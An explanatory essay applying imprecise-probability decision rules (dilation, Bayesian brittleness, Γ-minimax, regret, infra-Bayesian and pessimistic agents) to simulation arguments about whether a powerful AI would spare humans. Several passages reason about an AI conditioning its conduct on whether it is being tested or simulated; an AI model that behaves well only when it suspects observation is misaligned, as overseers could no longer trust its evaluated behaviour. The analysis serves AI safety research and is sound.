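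For an argument about simulators, this means even very wide limits on u are much better than none. If u lies between 10⁻³⁰ and 10³⁰, a Bayes factor above 10²⁹ makes acting robust. That is about as much evidence as 97 heads in a row would give that a coin is two-headed rather than fair. No real inquiry is likely to find that much evidence, but the analyst can at least state how much more is needed.

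Another proposal is to discard priors under which the evidence was extremely improbable. That would remove the priors that still favor universal illness after 100 negative tests, but not priors that differ only in how they divide probability among equivalent scenarios, since they all give the evidence the same probability.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range no matter what it turns out to be, as it did with White's painted coin. Statisticians call this dilation. For example, suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads with an unknown probability p, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both out of sight. The probability that they match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for every p. Then you learn that the fair coin landed heads. The coins now match only if the other coin also landed heads, so the probability of a match is p and ranges from 0 to 1. If the fair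 coin had landed tails, the probability would be 1 − p, with the same range.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) discusses a similar pair of coins and says that the original opinion looks too precise, or the later one too imprecise, or both. White objects that someone who can predict such a change should start with the wider range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the two possible results lead to different sets of priors, even though their ranges look alike. Someone who puts p at 0.9 gives a match a probability of 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and these average to the original 1/2.

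Dilation can make a robust conclusion fragile. Suppose an AI gives the ordinary world a probability of 0.5, and otherwise expects a simulator who has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to reward or punish the act. In the standard example, acting has an expected gain of −0.5 under every prior, so refraining is robust. The AI then learns that the coin, if there was one, landed heads, but it has no idea which side means a reward. The expected gain now runs from −5.5 to 4.5, depending on the prior. Discarding priors that fit the evidence badly would not help, because every prior gave heads the same probability. The range widened because the AI learned how the coin landed without learning what heads means, and learning that too would settle whether to act.

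Someone who maximizes the lowest expected value may pay to avoid such news. A bet on the two coins that wins 3 if they match and loses 2 if they do not has an expected value of 0.5 before anyone looks, so this person would accept it. After seeing the fair coin, they would refuse it, because the lowest expected value would then be −2. They would therefore pay up to 0.5 to avoid looking. By contrast, Good showed in 1967 that for someone with a single prior, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

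*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that dilation depends on the rule used to update a set of priors, and that choosing a rule amounts to making an assumption about how information came to be missing. Some rules can instead cause contraction, in which the range narrows whatever one learns. Contraction is also undesirable, because the narrowing comes from the rule rather than the finding.

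### Bayesian brittleness

In the two-coin case, the Bayes factor for a match depends on p, so it varies from prior to prior. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows how extreme this effect can become. It begins with a robust example. A bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91. Small errors in the assumed number of coins or their fairness hardly change this probability.

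Now suppose the data are decimal numbers between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants the mean of the distribution that produced them. The analyst has precise prior opinions about the distribution's mean, its mean square and any finite number of similar summaries. Γ contains every prior that agrees with those opinions. If the measurements are precise enough, different priors in Γ can give almost any posterior estimate of the mean from 0 to 1, however many summaries and data points there are.

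A smaller example in the paper shows how this happens. A parameter θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and higher values of θ make numbers near 1 more common. After a single measurement of 0.5, an ordinary model estimates the mean at 1/2. The altered model is nearly identical, but when θ is below 0.999, it makes numbers in a tiny interval around 0.5 about a billion times less probable. The two models can be made arbitrarily similar before the measurement. After it, the altered model puts almost all its probability on values of θ above 0.999, and its estimate of the mean jumps to nearly 1. A mirror-image model would bring the estimate close to 0.

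An analyst can limit such jumps by restricting how much the probability of the data may vary. In another of their examples, the quantity of interest is the share of the distribution at or above 0.75, and its highest estimate before any data is 0.5. Every distribution in the model must give the data a probability within a factor of α of some reference value. With very precise measurements, the highest posterior estimate is

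$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

This is Bayes' rule with even prior odds and a Bayes factor of α², the largest that the restriction allows. If α is 1, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the analyst learns nothing from the data. The estimate rises to 0.8 if α is 2 and to 0.99 if α is 10. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. When the tolerance applies to each data point separately, more data makes the problem worse. A tolerance of 10 percent per point gives an upper limit above 0.9999 after 50 points.

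Critics reply that the set of priors is too broad, because nobody would believe in a gap located exactly where the data fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst priors in a sensitivity analysis always depend on the data, so rejecting them for that reason would mean rejecting sensitivity analysis. They also doubt that anyone can say how much dependence is too much without circular reasoning.

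The discussion continued in the comments under Owhadi and Scovel's blog post *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, which also covers later results about small changes to a prior. The statistician Christian Hennig suggested that Bayesians could avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel granted that the worst priors in the original analysis do look silly, but said that these priors reveal directions in which a sensible prior is also unstable. Another commenter, David Rohde, proposed dividing the interval into a few regions. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this would restore robustness if the regions were coarse enough, but would reduce the ability to converge on the truth.

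The critics have the stronger case for arguments about AI, which usually involve a short list of scenarios. Such a list is already a coarse model, and the analyst can say roughly how probable the evidence is in each scenario. If each of those probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, K could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. One piece of evidence can then push each end of the range of u outward by at most a factor of 100, so the range stays bounded. For a range from 10⁻⁶ to 10², this still raises the Bayes factor needed to make acting robust from 10⁵ to 10⁷.

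After any observation, an analyst can make a simulation seem more likely by describing a simulator who wanted the AI to see exactly that. The observation is certain in that scenario, but if the simulator could equally well have wanted any of a million other things, the scenario should get only about a millionth of the prior for such simulators, which cancels the advantage. The analyst can avoid tailoring scenarios to the evidence by writing down the scenarios and their predictions before looking at it.

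### Checking whether inquiry could settle an argument

Before looking for evidence, an analyst can calculate how strong it would need to be. Acting becomes robust when K exceeds the break-even ratio divided by the lowest ratio in the set, and refraining becomes robust when K is less than the break-even ratio divided by the highest. If the set has no positive lower limit, no finite K can make acting robust, and if it has no upper limit, no positive K can make refraining robust.

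The analyst then lists what the inquiry might find and writes down the probability of each finding in every scenario, with a margin for error. If each finding has the same probability in every scenario, the inquiry is pointless. Otherwise, the analyst recomputes the range for each finding. The inquiry could settle the argument only if at least one finding would leave the same act better under every prior and would arrive before the choice is made.

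Suppose u lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10² and there are no opponents. Suppose also that physicists plan to look for a flaw that would appear with probability 0.5 in a rewarder's simulation and 10⁻⁸ in the ordinary world. Finding it would give a K of 5 × 10⁷, or 5 × 10⁵ if both probabilities were wrong by a factor of 10 in the unfavorable direction. Either value would make acting robust. Finding nothing would give a K of about 0.5, which would barely change the range, so this search could only ever establish that acting is better, not refraining.

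Whether current AI models recognize tests is a much easier question than whether simulators would test an AI for mercy or for killing, because evaluators know which situations are tests. Suppose the ratio of mercy tests to killing tests could be anything from 0.01 to 100, and the stakes are so large that the break-even ratio is about 1. A Bayes factor above 100 would then favor sparing humans even at the low end of that range. A survey of what people would reward in a simulation could provide such evidence only if simulators resemble the people they simulate, which an AI inside a simulation has no way to check. The simulator would have chosen which people the AI could survey, and a simulator who wanted to test for killing might well surround the AI with merciful humans.

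## Choosing an act when the priors disagree

If the range includes opposite answers and no obtainable evidence would narrow it, anyone who has to choose needs a rule that uses the whole set of priors. In the standard example, with u between 0.01 and 10 and v between 0.001 and 1, acting is worth between −5.4 and 9.0, while refraining is worth 0. Four common rules do not all lead to the same choice in this case.

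Let g(a) be the payoff of act a, and let E with the subscript π be the expected value under prior π. Γ-minimax picks the act whose worst expected loss over Γ is smallest. In terms of payoffs, this is the act whose lowest expected payoff is highest:

$$\max_a\ \min_{\pi\in\Gamma}\ E_\pi[g(a)]$$

Γ-minimax is appealing because its guarantee holds whichever prior in the set is right. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares it to playing against an opponent who picks the worst prior for the decision-maker. Under the worst prior in the set, acting is worth −5.4, so refraining is the Γ-minimax choice.

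Γ-minimax regret looks at how far each act falls short of the best one under the same prior, and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_a\ \max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\ \Big(\max_b E_\pi[g(b)]-E_\pi[g(a)]\Big)$$

Under minimax regret, missing a gain is as bad as suffering an equal loss. The largest regret is 5.4 for acting and 9.0 for refraining, so the better choice under this rule is to act.

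The other two rules only say which acts are permissible. An act is E-admissible if at least one prior in Γ makes it the best available:

$$\exists\,\pi\in\Gamma\ \ \forall b:\quad E_\pi[g(a)]\ge E_\pi[g(b)]$$

Someone who cannot rule out a prior has no grounds for ruling out the act it recommends. Maximality is more lenient, because it rejects an act only if one particular alternative is better under every prior. An act is therefore maximal if

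$$\forall b\ \ \exists\,\pi\in\Gamma:\quad E_\pi[g(a)]\ge E_\pi[g(b)]$$

In the standard example, both rules permit both acts. Troffaes shows that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options.

With three options, E-admissibility and maximality can differ, as some of Troffaes's bets show. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70. Bet A pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, bet B pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and bet C pays 2.35 either way. A is best when the probability of heads is below 0.4 and B is best when it is above 0.4, so C is never best and is not E-admissible. But C is maximal, because it beats A under some priors and B under others. Γ-minimax also selects C, since the expected payoff of either other bet could be less than 2.35. However, taking A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether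 the coin lands heads or tails. Anyone who can randomize should therefore reject C, and Troffaes proves that E-admissibility and maximality always agree once such mixtures are available.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Randomizing between acting and refraining also lowers the largest regret in the standard example. If someone acts with probability p, the largest regret is 5.4p when acting is the mistake and 9.0(1 − p) when refraining is. Setting p to about 0.62 makes these equal and minimizes the largest regret, at about 3.4. Randomizing does not help under Γ-minimax, because any chance of acting lowers the worst expected payoff below 0.

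The figure of 3.4 applies only until the random draw. If the result is to act, the largest regret returns to 5.4, and someone who recalculated at that point would want to randomize again.

*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies mixtures in a problem where data cannot fully revise the prior. A policymaker has experimental data, but the policy's effect in the target population may differ from its effect in the experiment by up to a known amount. Even unlimited data might not show whether the policy would help or harm that population. If the updated priors still disagree about this, the choice that minimizes the largest regret is always a mixture. The policymaker can implement it by applying the policy to a fraction of the population, but a single irreversible choice can't be divided this way.

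They calculate regret slightly differently, measuring the shortfall in each scenario before averaging. In the standard example, regret is then 5.5 for acting and 9.1 for refraining, and the best mixture acts with probability 0.65, so the results change little.

### How small changes alter the choice

Regret, E-admissibility and maximality depend only on the differences between the acts' payoffs, but Γ-minimax does not. Suppose R takes away 10 for refraining instead of giving 10 for acting. Acting is still better by 10 in that scenario, but the worst expected payoff is now −9.1 for refraining and −5.5 for acting, so acting is the Γ-minimax choice. For an agent that follows this rule, it matters whether a simulator rewards good behavior or punishes bad behavior, even if the difference in payoff is the same.

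Γ-minimax regret is sensitive to other details. Raising the upper limit on v from 1 to 10 increases the largest regret of acting from 5.4 to 9.2. This exceeds the 9.0 for refraining, so refraining becomes the recommended act. Adding an option that nobody would choose can have the same effect. Suppose a third act, resisting, loses 1 in the ordinary world, loses 10 if a rewarder is watching and gains 10 if an opponent is. Someone who acts when an opponent is likely now also misses the gain from resisting, so the largest regret of acting rises to 9.9. The largest regret of refraining stays at 9.0, so refraining is recommended, although resisting has a largest regret of 18.2.

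| Change to the standard example | Γ-minimax | Γ-minimax regret | E-admissibility and maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refrain | Act | Permit both |
| R punishes refraining instead of rewarding acting | Act | Act | Permit both |
| v may be as high as 10 | Refrain | Refrain | Permit both |
| Resisting is also possible | Refrain | Refrain | Permit all three |

This strengthens Williamson's worry that the boundaries of a set are too precise. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, respond to such worries by pointing out that precise boundaries are sometimes natural. In the Monty Hall game, for example, the rules forbid the host to open the door that hides the prize, so the probability that the host opens it is exactly 0. No such rule limits how common opponents are among simulators. An analyst who uses Γ-minimax regret should therefore report the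 limit at which the choice changes, which is about 8 for v.

### Choosing before or after learning something

An agent that expects to learn something before it acts can apply Γ-minimax in two ways. The unconditional version chooses a policy δ, which specifies an act for every possible observation X, by its worst expected loss over the original priors. The conditional version waits for the observation x, updates every prior, and then chooses an act. With L for the loss and Y for the unknown fact on which it depends, the two versions are

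$$\min_\delta\ \max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\ E_\pi[L(\delta(X),Y)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_a\ \max_{\pi\in\Gamma}\ E_\pi[L(a,Y)\mid X=x]$$

With a single prior, both versions lead to the same acts. With a set of priors they can disagree.

In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent guesses a hidden digit and loses 1 if it is wrong. The digit is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. The agent first sees a signal, but knows nothing about how the signal relates to the digit. The best policy is to guess 1 whatever the signal is, which has an expected loss of 1/3 under every prior. After the agent updates on the signal, however, the probability that the digit is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, which is a case of dilation. The conditional version now guesses at random, because that limits the expected loss to 1/2. The agent knows in advance that it would depart from the best policy in this way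 after either signal, which is called time inconsistency.

Time inconsistency could make an AI in the standard example give up an expected gain. Suppose the AI is sure that the probabilities are 0.5 for B, 0.4 for R and 0.1 for O, so acting has an expected gain of 2.5. It is about to learn whether some claim about its situation is true, but has no idea how the claim is related to the three scenarios. Before it learns the answer, the policy of acting whatever the answer has an expected gain of 2.5 under every prior. After either answer, though, some of the updated priors make an opponent almost certain, so an AI using the conditional version refrains and gains nothing.

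Updating can also make an agent ignore good evidence. Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, considers an agent whose set contains every possible prior. Suppose this agent must guess the digit using a test that is right 99 percent of the time. The policy of trusting the test is wrong 1 percent of the time, whatever the digit is. But the updated set still contains every probability from 0 to 1, so an agent that uses the conditional version guesses at random and is wrong half the time.

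Grünwald and Halpern explain the disagreement by imagining a bookie who picks a prior from the set to make the agent lose. The unconditional version is the agent's best strategy if the bookie has to pick before the signal appears, and the conditional version is best if the bookie can wait for the signal. An agent that changes its mind halfway has switched from the first game to the second. An AI whose scenario does not depend on what it learns is in the first game and should keep to its policy. An AI is in the second game if its simulator waits to see what it has learned before deciding what to reward.

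The two versions agree if Γ meets a condition called rectangularity. Suppose that one prior in the set puts the probability of a 1 at 1/3 after either signal, that another puts it at 2/3 after either signal, and that both give the two signals equal probability. A rectangular set must then also contain the priors that put it at 1/3 after one signal and 2/3 after the other. In general, it contains every such combination. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for a rectangular set, the acts chosen by the conditional version also form an optimal policy. But enlarging a set to make it rectangular can discard information. In the digit example, the enlarged set would contain every possible prior, so the agent would lose the one thing it knew about the digit.

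Giacomini and colleagues point out another advantage of the unconditional version. Under standard conditions, it never selects a policy that another policy matches in every state of the world and beats in at least one. The conditional version lacks this guarantee, but it is much easier to compute because it deals only with the observation the agent actually made. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find that the two versions of Γ-minimax regret also generally disagree. An AI that may later learn whether it is in a simulation should therefore choose a policy beforehand, if it can compute one.

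### Caution, exploitation and paralysis

Γ-minimax can seem too cautious because a single prior is enough to rule out an act. In the standard example, it allows acting only if acting has no expected loss under any prior in the set. If the expected payoff of acting ranged from −0.01 to 9.0 across the priors, Γ-minimax would still rule it out. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use regret partly because earlier work found that minimizing the worst loss gives trivial treatment recommendations.

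Grünwald and Halpern reply that the Γ-minimax choice is often also the best choice under a maximum-entropy prior, which people do not usually consider pessimistic. In the standard example, that prior gives each scenario the same probability, as the principle of indifference does, and refraining is the better choice under it too. But if the analyst divides the rewarders into two kinds, refraining becomes the worse choice under the maximum-entropy prior, while it remains the Γ-minimax choice. The agreement therefore depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios.

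The next objection is that other people can exploit an agent that follows Γ-minimax. Suppose one ticket pays 10 if a ball is red, another pays 10 if it is black, and the probability of red could be anything from 0 to 1. Each ticket has a worst-case expected value of 0, but tossing a fair coin to decide which one to take has an expected value of 5 under every prior. The agent would therefore choose the toss over a certain 4. Once it holds a ticket, the worst-case expected value is 0, so it would sell the ticket for 1 and end up with less than the 4 it turned down.

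This works only on an agent that neither looks ahead nor keeps to a plan. An agent that foresaw the sale would take the 4. An agent that chose a policy at the start and stuck to it would keep its ticket and expect 5, although it would have to ignore its later view that the ticket might be worthless. Elga's two bets on the rain pose a similar problem for the permissive rules, which allow someone to refuse both.

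E-admissibility and maximality permit every act in the standard example and do not rank them. This draws the opposite complaint, that they leave the agent paralyzed. But permitting both acts does not favor refraining, which needs as much justification as acting. The agent can use another rule to choose among the permitted acts. Minimizing the largest regret is a reasonable choice because it never selects an act that maximality rejects, although the result depends on the limits of Γ and on the available options.

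Learning that both acts are permissible is useful to someone who only wants to judge an argument. It means the argument does not settle the question without a further claim about the priors, and the tipping factor shows how strong that claim must be.

### Judging an argument and predicting an AI

An analyst's set of priors contains those the analyst can't rule out. The AI in the argument may not have such a set. If it has a single prior and maximizes expected value, an analyst who doesn't know that prior has to work out what the AI would do under each one it might have. In the standard example, it would act under some of these priors and refrain under others. Refraining is the Γ-minimax choice, but this is a reason to predict that the AI will refrain only if the AI itself follows Γ-minimax with a similar set of priors.

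The analyst's own decisions also have different payoffs from the AI's. Suppose a company could drop a safeguard because of an argument that the AI will act. Dropping it saves 1 if the AI acts and loses 100 if the AI refrains. If the probability that the AI acts ranges from 0.1 to 0.99 across the set of priors, the expected loss from dropping the safeguard ranges from 89.9 to 0.01. The company should therefore keep the safeguard under every prior in the set, although it has little idea what the AI will do.

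To predict what an AI would do, the analyst needs evidence about how it makes decisions. Most of the AIs in these arguments do not exist yet, but researchers have designed some agents that choose the act with the best worst case.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that cannot describe their world completely. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. This assumption is implausible when the agent's world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex.

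An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore leaves some things open. For each act x, a hypothesis h gives a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the environment may choose any of them, even adversarially. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. It can predict objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but for the people around it, it can give only a set of possible distributions. With r for the reward, the value of a hypothesis is the best expected reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis to be true:

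$$V_h=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h(x)}\ E_P[r]$$

This is Γ-minimax, stated in terms of rewards. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the same rule to simple bets. If the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent will pay at most 30 for a ticket that pays 100 on red, and at most 40 for one that pays 100 otherwise. It values the two tickets at a total of 70 when it considers them separately, although together they are certain to pay 100.

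The agent also has to learn which hypothesis is true. Regret here is the difference between the agent's total reward and what it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. For problems in which linear equations describe each hypothesis, Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can keep this regret to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. If the environment also satisfies a more favorable hypothesis in the same class, the agent's average reward will eventually reach at least about the value of that hypothesis.

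Appel and Kosoy did not address how long the computation would take. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a restricted version of the linear problem, in which the possible acts and outcomes each fill a ball. It also proves that several slight generalizations are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

A simpler algorithm in their paper shows how such an agent learns. For each act, the agent keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible, and this set is very small at first. It tries any act whose set is still empty, and otherwise repeats the act whose set has the best worst case. If the average result falls outside that act's set, the agent enlarges the set to include it. The agent therefore starts optimistic and becomes more pessimistic only when the evidence requires it.

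Infra-Bayesianism also has an update rule designed to avoid time inconsistency. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind for simple problems. Each item in its set consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a weight λ and a fixed amount of value b. An observation L changes these to

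$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the payoff of a history. The rule adds to b the payoff the agent expected from the histories that do not fit the observation, and then rescales the results. An ordinary update would drop those histories.

The rule would help the AI about to learn whether a claim about its situation was true. After learning the answer, the AI would still count what its policy would have earned if the answer had been different. Acting would then be worth 2.5 in total under every prior. Refraining could be worth as little as −1.5, because under some priors all the rewarders are associated with the answer the AI received. The AI would therefore keep to its policy, which it can do only if it remembers what it would have done after the other answer.

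Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on a choice between two levers, one of which paid off 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In risky worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, it and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior both had a catastrophe rate of 4 percent, compared with 65 percent for a Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of only 1 percent. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

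The comparison therefore favors the infra-Bayesian agent only when the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong in the dangerous direction. The result of another of their tests depends even more on which Bayesian agents are used for comparison. One lever gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, and would continue even if the first kept giving more rewards, in case an adversary was luring it. The Bayesian agents in that test were each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the second lever too.

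### Pessimistic agents

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) start from a single prior over a countable set of world-models. Their agent updates this prior by Bayes' rule, ranks the models by probability, and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case value among the models it kept. If nobody has tried an act, a few of those models may predict that it would be disastrous, so the agent avoids it.

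An agent like this would explore too little on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor, who could be a human, choose for it. It is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's way of choosing is among those the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

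"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" shows that, for a suitable class of models and a high enough pessimism parameter β, the agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, even if its designers did not know how to describe the event. The result applies to an idealized agent that nobody could run. The paper also reports that Chris Gaskett found in earlier experiments that extreme pessimism did more harm than good, which is a reason not to set β too close to 1.

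The choice of β also determines whether the agent considers a speculative scenario at all. Suppose the ordinary world has a probability of 0.9, a rewarder 0.07 and an opponent 0.03. With β at 0.95, the agent ignores the opponent, whatever punishment it threatens, but with β at 0.98, the agent gives the opponent as much weight as the ordinary world. If all three scenarios predict the same observations, evidence can't revise the prior over them, so the prior and β permanently determine which ones the agent keeps.

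Other cautious designs don't use a set of priors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that estimates the probability of harm by averaging over all plausible readings of its instructions, so it can reject an act that is dangerous under only some of those readings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations.

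The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) has a single prior that includes every conceivable environment, so it can never rule out that an unprecedented event would bring the lowest possible reward from then on. If that reward is low enough, even a small probability of it makes the agent hand control to a mentor. This agent would take seriously an improbable opponent that Cohen and Hutter's agent would ignore, if the threatened loss were large enough.

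## Simulation arguments and whether an AI would spare humans

An AI deciding whether to take simulators seriously has to estimate how common simulations are. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilizations at our level reach a "posthuman" stage with vastly more computing power; almost no posthuman civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors; or almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

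Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and N_I the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as the history it copies, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

$$f_{\text{sim}}=\frac{f_P\,f_I\,N_I}{f_P\,f_I\,N_I+1}$$

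Bostrom expects N_I to be enormous. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform about 10⁴² per second. One such computer could therefore simulate that history at least a million times every second.

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one, so it serves as a prior ratio. Nobody has data on f_P or f_I. The table assumes a million simulations per interested civilization and varies the share of civilizations that become posthuman and interested in running simulations.

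| Share that become posthuman and interested (f_P f_I) | Simulated people per unsimulated person | Fraction simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.99999 |

Raising the number of simulations to 10¹² would lift even the first row to 0.999. With enough computing power, the fraction is close to 1 for every prior that puts the share above some positive lower limit, but that limit needs a defense. Bostrom points out that a very low f_I would require nearly all advanced civilizations to converge on a state where hardly anyone with the means wanted to run such simulations, or where laws reliably stopped those who did. If computers cannot support consciousness, the share of civilizations that simulate conscious people would be exactly zero, and Bostrom assumes that they can.

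The formula can also give the wrong fraction of simulated people when civilizations differ in population. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022) illustrates this with two civilizations. One has 10 people and runs 1,000 simulations of them, and the other has a billion people and runs none. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, but the true fraction is about 1 in 100,000. The formula also ignores unsimulated people whom a posthuman civilization might place on a planet made to look like early Earth. *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator* (Cannon, 2025) extends the argument from computer simulations to every feasible way of creating a world.

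Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction to a belief about oneself. If x percent of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing you know suggests which group you belong to, you should put your chance of living in one at x percent. He compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that x percent of the population carries without any visible effect. Someone who has never had a gene test should put their chance of carrying it at x percent.

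This principle is much narrower than the one that gave conflicting answers about the box factory. It applies only to which observer you are in a given world, not to how probable each kind of world is, so it doesn't rule out any part of the table's range.

### Kipping's even odds

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping tried to fill this gap by assigning probabilities to the kinds of world. He merged Bostrom's first two claims into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations. In the rival hypothesis, one base civilization creates λ simulated realities. Each of these creates λ more with probability p, and so on, until the lowest level has too little computing power to continue. N is the total number of simulated realities.

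Kipping gives each hypothesis a prior of one half. The evidence is only that one is a thinking being in some reality, which is certain under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor is 1. Averaging over the two hypotheses, he finds

$$P(\text{base reality})=\frac12+\frac{1}{2(N+1)}$$

The probability of living in the base reality is 0.75 with one simulated reality and 0.5005 with 999. As the number of simulated realities grows, the probability of being simulated approaches one half but never reaches it.

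That limit comes from the prior. If the simulation hypothesis has a prior of π instead of one half, the probability of being simulated is πN/(N + 1), which is almost exactly π when N is large. In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Bostrom objected that one could equally well apply indifference to his three original claims and give each of them one third. Kipping thinks the simulation hypothesis deserves a lower prior because it is much more elaborate. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests dividing belief evenly among the three claims, but he later put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20 percent.

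The Bayes factor of 1 is also open to dispute because it depends on the rule for self-location. Under the self-indication assumption, it would be N + 1, which gave odds of about 500 to 1 in the earlier example with 999 simulated AIs.

Kipping adds that if humans started running such simulations, we would almost certainly be simulated ourselves. The hypothesis that no simulations exist would then be false, and the probability that ours is the base reality would fall to λ/N, because only one of the N/λ realities that run simulations is the base. This assumes that simulators usually let their simulations run further ones. If they never do, N equals λ and the probability is 1, so a civilization that ran simulations would know that it was not simulated. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, also rejects the common view that finding many simulations must raise the odds of being in one. For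 the same reason, an AI that watches humans build simulators shouldn't take this as evidence that it is in a simulation without considering whether its own simulators would have let those humans build them.

### How much of Bostrom's argument survives

Carlsmith accepts that Bostrom's argument contains something important but objects to resting it on estimates of computing power. One objection, drawn partly from Birch's *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, is that the argument relies on some scientific findings and drops others without explanation. Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed assume that the simulators take shortcuts, such as leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, showing distant stars in compressed form, and editing the memories of anyone who notices a mistake. But the science that supports his estimates of what a planet-sized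 computer could do also implies that the stars are real. Someone who accepted all of that science would conclude that they were not in one of the simulations that take these shortcuts.

The other objection is that people in a simulation have never seen the world outside it, so they should be unsure how powerful its computers are. Carlsmith shows that the argument allows little of this doubt. Suppose you are 99 percent confident in the estimates of computing power, and the other 1 percent covers only cases where the estimates are wrong and you are in a simulation. Suppose also that if the estimates are right, the probability that you are simulated is one third. Then if you are simulated, the probability that the estimates are right about the outside world's computers is 33/34, or 97 percent, which is remarkably high for a world you have never observed.

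He therefore defends a version with fewer premises. Its only claim is that you cannot believe both that almost everyone with experiences like yours is simulated and that you are an exception. If you give a probability of 0.2 to a world with 999,999 simulated people for every unsimulated one, the probability that you are an unsimulated person in that world can be at most one in five million. Every prior in Γ should satisfy this constraint, but it doesn't narrow the range of f_sim.

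Thomas draws a much stronger conclusion from similar premises. If R is the number of simulated people per unsimulated person, then for each value of R, being simulated must be R times as probable as being unsimulated. Adding over all the possible values gives

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{unsimulated})}=E[R\mid\text{unsimulated}]$$

Suppose you assume that you are unsimulated and, based on where technology is heading, see a 1 percent chance of a future with a million simulated people for every real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is 10,000, so the odds that you are simulated are 10,000 to 1. Carlsmith replies that we need not accept this conclusion, but that it is a reason to be wary of keeping everyday beliefs unchanged once we assume we are unsimulated. If you instead gave that world a 1 percent probability before assuming anything about yourself, the chance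 that you are one of its few unsimulated people is about 10⁻⁸, and the odds that you are simulated are only about 1 to 100. The same 1 percent can thus produce odds that differ by a factor of a million, depending on whether you assign it before or after assuming you are unsimulated.

### Ten planets for one

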